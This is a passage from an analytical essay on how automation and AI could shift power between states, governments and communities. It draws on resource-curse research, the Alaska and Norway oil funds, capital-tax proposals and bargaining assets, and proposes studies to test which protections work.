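Suppose a region has minerals and mines worth $10 billion and fighting would destroy 30% of that, leaving $7 billion. If the attack costs $2 billion, occupation $3 billion and the resulting sanctions $3 billion, the attacker would lose $1 billion. If robots halved the cost of attacking and occupying, the attacker would gain $1.5 billion. Automation could therefore make a region worth conquering even if nobody's motives changed.

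The region can try to change each part of the inequality. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invader whose efforts damage the territory it wants, and finds that this strengthens the defender's position. In the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to blow up the Alpine tunnels that carried trains between Germany and Italy. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to Germany's decision not to invade, since the Swiss were also useful to Germany as bankers and suppliers. A mining region has less that it can threaten to destroy, because ore survives almost any bombardment.

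Trade can make conquest unattractive too. If the attacker in the example could gain $2 billion by buying the minerals, it would do better to buy them than to fight for a net gain of $1.5 billion. The owners of an industry that doubled every year might pay generously to avoid the delay of a war. But they might also run into limits on land and energy, and want more than their neighbours would sell.

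Past conquerors often wanted people to tax and put to work. A state with enough robots would need those people less, so it would have less reason to attack. It would also have less reason to treat the inhabitants well after a conquest, or to let them stay on the land.

A state that fears its rivals can attack a place that has little it wants for itself. In May 1940 Britain occupied neutral Iceland with about 750 marines, mainly to keep Germany from getting there first. Being poor and harmless did not protect Iceland, because its location was valuable in the war. An AI power might similarly seize a region with good launch sites or spare electricity to deny it to a competitor.

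Attempts at deterrence can also make a great power fear the community. If a region starts building weapons or AI that could badly hurt a great power, that power may strike before the project is finished. Communities are probably safest when their defences are hard to use for attack, their land has no special value to rivals, and buying what they have is cheaper than taking it. Conquest of entire states has been rare since 1945, which suggests that many small countries already meet these conditions or benefit from a strong norm against conquest.

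An attacker may be able to coerce a region without conquering it, either by blockading it until spare parts and medicines run out or by threatening one power plant at a time. Either approach costs much less than an occupation, so weapons that would deter an invasion may be useless against it. Large stocks of supplies and more than one trade route would help more.

### Evidence still missing

The war in Ukraine could soon show whether defenders can close the gaps that let drones through. If the share of long-range drones that get through stays near 10% as their numbers multiply, larger attacks will keep causing proportionately more damage. If that share falls sharply even as attackers improve their methods, defenders are starting to close the gaps. Judging this would require both governments to release records of hits as well as interceptions, which they are unlikely to do until the war is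 over.

Better records would also show how many drones, pilots and repair crews it takes to destroy each target. Neither side publishes reliable figures.

Governments could use exercises to learn how well a small region can defend itself. One team would defend a region of a million people on a fixed budget, and another would attack with ten times as much money. Halfway through, the organisers would cut off all the defenders' imports. They would then repeat the exercise with fewer people per drone on both sides. If the defenders could still inflict heavy losses with almost all the fighting automated and no imports, the case for local deterrence would be much stronger than it is now. If they collapsed within weeks, money for weapons would be better spent on stockpiles, shelters and allies.

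## Does independence come from owning machines or from political guarantees?

A community that relies on allies instead of weapons depends on promises, even if it owns robots. If it can't stop a stronger government from taking the robots, it keeps them only as long as that government respects its property. So it isn't obvious that owning robots gives the community anything that good laws, treaties and a regular income from the state wouldn't.

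Ownership does change how a stronger actor can hurt the town. A government that pays residents an income can harm them by leaving the payment out of the next budget. To take away 2,000 robots, it has to send someone to collect them or get the maker to lock them. Seizing robots is usually slower and harder to hide than cutting a payment, so residents have more time to go to court or find allies, though whether they succeed depends on politics.

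### States that can live without their taxpayers

Oil-producing states, the model for the intelligence curse, are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can live on income that few of their people help to produce. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments stay in power. Other minerals mostly don't have this effect.

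The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, spend generously and pay the army well, so fewer people demand a say. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that supports part of this. Villagers monitored their officials more closely after a treatment based on taxation, but not after one based on a windfall.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that something else, such as a country's history, might make it both rich in oil and undemocratic. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, higher resource income went with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

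Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

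Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Haber and Menaldo compare oil states only with their own past, which hides this difference.

The effect is fairly small in Andersen and Ross's model. About $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one to five points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assume the change began. They can't prove that nationalisation caused this effect. Lall corrected for missing data and reached the same conclusion about the period after nationalisation, but Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

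Countries whose oil is running down provide better evidence about leverage. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 points out of 100, relative to the general trend among these countries. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. The peaks came in different years, so a single world event can't explain the pattern, although something else could have happened around the same time in some countries.

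People therefore seem to gain influence when their government runs short of money that doesn't come from them. This supports the pessimists' argument about labour leverage. It also suggests that state ownership isn't a sufficient remedy, since the oil problem appeared after governments in poorer countries had taken the industry back from foreign companies.

### Norway and Alaska

Oil doesn't seem to do the same damage to established democracies. Ross reports mixed results, with some studies finding that oil makes them more stable. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969. It saves the revenue in a national fund, now worth roughly $2 trillion, and limits yearly spending to about what it expects the fund to earn. Van der Ploeg's survey *Natural Resources* (2011) names Botswana as another success. Botswana also held elections before finding diamonds, although one party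 then governed until 2024.

Norway shows that good institutions can handle a windfall. But its government still depends on its citizens, who work and pay high taxes, because the country's oil fund covers only about a quarter of government spending. We therefore can't infer from Norway what would happen to people whose government no longer needed them.

Alaska gave its people a more direct stake. A 1976 constitutional amendment created the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. A legal formula set the amount until 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of it. One serving and two former legislators sued (*Wielechowski v. Alaska*, Justia). In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the veto because the amendment didn't reserve the fund's income for dividends. In a passage quoted by iNFOnews,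 the court said the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

The formula is still in state law, and News From The States reports that it would pay roughly $3,800 per person. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives this year's payment as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief. Much of the difference pays for public services that residents also use, but they had no legal way to claim the full amount.

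Alaskans can still vote. The Juneau Empire notes that since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. The constitution has protected the fund but not the dividend, which has depended on what politicians think voters will punish.

### How far AI income resembles oil income

A government that taxed data centres instead of wages would resemble an oil state in that most of its revenue would come from a few sites that need few workers. Evidence from oil states suggests that such a government should set up strong institutions before the money arrives.

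Besides still needing people as soldiers and police, oil states differ from states that would live on AI in several ways:

- Oil fields stay where they are, but investors can build the next data centre or robot factory in another country.
- Oil production eventually peaks. AI income might keep growing, so people might never get the second chance that a decline in oil gave them.
- Oil made only some countries less dependent on their people, and the rest of the world could put pressure on them or take in those who left. AI could affect most countries at once.

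Most of these differences make AI income more dangerous than oil income. But many of the countries where AI is most advanced are already rich democracies, and oil seems to have done the least harm in such countries.

### Taxing capital when it can leave

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would remove a natural limit on inequality. Today, when rich people build more machines, workers to operate them become scarcer, so wages rise and each additional machine earns less. If robots could operate the machines, wages would no longer rise in this way, and almost all income would go to whoever owned capital. The richest 1% of US households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%.

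Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel suggest the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Richer people tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the gap would probably keep growing.

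They therefore recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would need international agreement because capital moves easily. Suppose an investor has $1 million of machines in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but reinvests all the profits in the other country. Once the total has grown from $2 million to $3 million, the other country has $2 million of it, twice as much as the country that raised its tax. This takes about eight years at a return of 5% a year, and about seven months at 100% a year.

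A small state that relied on taxing other people's robots could quickly lose its tax base if the owners moved them abroad to escape the tax. Owning some robots itself would be safer, since it would have no such reason to move them.

Tom Holden objected that governments could equalise incomes after tax by taxing consumption instead of capital. Trammell and Patel accept this and add that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. But the largest investors would still earn the highest returns, so very few people would end up owning most of the capital. A consumption tax could leave everyone comfortable while one family owned nearly all the robots, and everyone else would then depend on a government strong enough to tax that family.

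Scott Alexander, writing before Trammell and Patel, was more optimistic about politics than they were. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he finds it fairly likely that governments would stay in control and that voters would turn against permanently rich people who no longer did anything useful. He suggests making sure that AI systems obey the elected government over their makers, which would help against companies but not against a president who ignored the voters.

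Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive automation because power can also come from being able to cause destruction. They want people to have enough of this power to demand a say but too little to cause a global catastrophe. They don't explain how to arrange this, and the danger of pathogens makes it hard to see how anyone could do it safely.

### Four ways to give people a stake

| Arrangement | What people get | Who can take it away |
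|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Money to spend on anything | The government that pays, in its next budget |
| Shares in a national fund, or capital for each person | Income, and sometimes votes in companies | Legislators, foreign governments where the fund invests, or people who buy the shares cheaply |
| Locally owned robots and AI models | Food, repairs and administration | Makers who lock the robots or withhold parts, a stronger government, or local leaders |
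| Federations and alliances | Protection and a stronger position in negotiations | The strongest members, or any member that accepts a separate deal |

Cash payments are the easiest to set up and the easiest to stop. A fund lasts longer because it has assets of its own, but it has to be very large to replace wages. At a 4% return, a fund needs $500,000 per resident to pay everyone $20,000 a year. Norway's fund holds roughly $350,000 per resident, and Alaska's, which Fortune (2025) put at $83 billion, holds about $112,000. If automation raised returns to 20%, Alaska's fund could pay about $22,000 a year, so it matters a great deal whether countries buy their shares before or after the boom.

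IPPR's *Ownership and inequality in the robotic age* proposes a citizens' wealth fund for Britain, along with employee ownership and profit sharing. A government could also give each person capital of their own. When Russia privatised its industry in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of people gained control of much of the economy. In a world without wages, someone who sold their shares could never earn them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might be necessary to limit how fast people spend their capital, though this would give them less freedom to use it.

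A fund that invests abroad also depends on foreign governments. In 2022, Western countries froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in response to the invasion of Ukraine. A government could freeze a small state's assets for worse reasons.

Public AI models are harder to take away. Nobody can recall Switzerland's Apertus, for example. Its largest version, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters, and its builders trained it on about 15 trillion fragments of text. By the approximation used earlier, this took about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations. That is slightly more than Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, yet Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out, so computing power was evidently not the only obstacle. Apertus works best as a fallback that Switzerland and others can adapt, and it doesn't give the country much influence over frontier developers.

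Medium-sized countries could do more together. Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands produce more than $20 trillion a year between them. A quarter of 1% of that would match the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026, so they could plausibly pay for a frontier project. They also have the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines and two of the three suppliers of memory for AI chips, but they would still need chips from TSMC. They would also have to agree on where to build the data centres and who could give orders to the AI. Towns and small states would gain a second supplier, but to get more than that they would need seats on its board or a treaty right to use its models.

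Sovereignty alone offers less protection than it might seem. Trammell and Patel recall that in 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers. Switzerland, a rich, armed and independent country, gave up its banking secrecy. Many people will think that was a good result, but the same pressure could work against a country trying to protect something better.

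### What communities could bargain with besides labour

A community that no longer has labour leverage may still have something that others need. Suppose a buyer loses L dollars a year without it and needs T years to find a replacement. The most the buyer should pay to avoid losing the supply is roughly

L × T

If losing the output of a community's mine would cost an industry $1 billion a year and opening another mine would take ten years, access is worth up to $10 billion to the industry. If robots could open the other mine in two years, access would be worth at most $2 billion, or less if the industry could seize the community's mine for less. Automation can therefore weaken the community's bargaining position even if the industry needs just as much ore as before.

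| Asset | Why others need it | When it would lose its value |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and grid connections | Data centres need power now | Perhaps within years, once developers can build their own supply quickly |
| Minerals | Motors, batteries and chips use them | When robots open new mines or engineers find substitutes |
| Chip-making equipment | Nobody else can make the best machines | Perhaps in a decade or more, but sooner if AI helps rivals copy them |
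| New data | Models need current and local information | Almost at once for data that others can copy, much later for data that keeps changing |
| Land | Solar panels and factories need space | Its value would probably rise, along with the temptation to seize it |

These durations are rough guesses. Land and minerals may also bring in less than people hope. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, they would not receive much more than that for a long time. Foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources. The share of world income going to natural resources would rise if robots and solar panels eventually filled the available land, but a community would have to keep its land until then to benefit.

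Equipment makers have a stronger position today, but their governments may not be free to use it. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, largely because of pressure from the United States, where some of ASML's parts are made. An asset gives a country less independence if a stronger ally can decide who may buy it.

Data is a special case because copying it costs almost nothing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition therefore drives its price towards zero, and that most of the benefit goes to whoever can collect and process the most data. They want journalists, researchers, artists and local communities to pool their rights and let trusted organisations negotiate for them, as unions do for workers. These organisations could demand payment,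 reports on how developers use the data, and limits on what the resulting AI may do.

For this to work, producers would have to stop AI companies from scraping the material, and governments would have to confirm that such groups don't break competition law. If ten hospitals had equally useful records and nine joined, a developer could still buy from the tenth. A group also can't withdraw what companies have already copied, so its bargaining power comes from information that doesn't exist yet, such as next year's patient records or new laboratory results. Even this information would lose value if AI could run its own experiments.

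Sellers of any of these assets do better if they act together. Cooperating through OPEC in the 1960s and 1970s helped oil exporters take profits from companies that had dominated them for decades. Tight oil supplies also helped. Such blocs are always at risk from members who quietly sell more than agreed. The gains went to governments, many of which used the money to stay in power. A bloc of small states could likewise win a great deal from AI companies without giving their citizens any say.

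### Power inside the community

Local leaders can dominate people too. Ross discusses seven studies of local politics in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States, all of which found that windfalls from oil, minerals or central government helped elected officials stay in office longer. In one Brazilian study, a 10% rise in central government transfers was associated with 10 to 12 percentage points more corruption in federal audits and with less educated candidates for mayor. In parts of India, higher mineral prices helped candidates with criminal records win.

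These towns still had workers and taxpayers. A mayor who controlled 2,000 robots might need residents even less, because the robots could maintain the roads and guard the town hall. The mayor could also refuse to send a robot to repair a critic's roof, which would be harder if the robots were spread among households instead of kept in one municipal fleet. But a single fleet would be cheaper to maintain, so the town might have to pay more to protect its residents' freedom.

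Outside guarantees can protect people from their own local governments, as federal law did for Black voters in the American South in the 1960s. A federation that lets towns run their own machines could still require elections, independent courts and public accounts.

Residents also need a right to leave. The threat of leaving restrains a bad leader, but only if people have somewhere to go and can take something with them. Alaskans generally lose their dividend when they move away for good. A member of a robot cooperative might lose food, repairs and housing together. Leaving would be realistic if members could keep their shares or if the national government paid them an income, so payments from a central government can make people freer in their own communities.

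For people to be able to leave a town, other towns would also have to let them in. Towns today often want workers, but residents of a fully automated town might see a newcomer only as another person to feed. A right to leave would then be of little use without a right to settle elsewhere, and only a larger political body could enforce that second right.

### How to tell which protects people better

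Researchers could look for cases where a central government broke its promises to local communities, for example by cutting their funding or suspending their councils. They could then compare communities that owned their land, power stations or water systems with similar ones that rented them. Ownership protected the owners if they still had more say over local decisions than the renters ten years later, but not if the government seized the assets or replaced the people running them.

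Researchers could compare communities that own very little but have strong constitutional rights with communities that own valuable assets but have weak rights. The comparison would need care, because well-governed places are more likely both to own assets and to have good courts. Cases where a community gained its assets by accident, such as when minerals were found on one side of a boundary, would be more convincing.

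An experiment could build on the one in Indonesia. Researchers would give some villages machines, some a fund and some yearly cash payments, all of equal value. Half of each group would also get enforceable rules on public accounts and elections. After several years, researchers would check how closely residents monitored their officials, whether officials had taken the benefits for themselves, and how many people who wanted to leave could afford to. If villages with machines but no rules stayed well governed, ownership would matter more than the oil evidence suggests. If the rules accounted for most of the difference in outcomes, whichever benefit the villages had received, a community with a limited budget should secure its political rights before it buys more robots.
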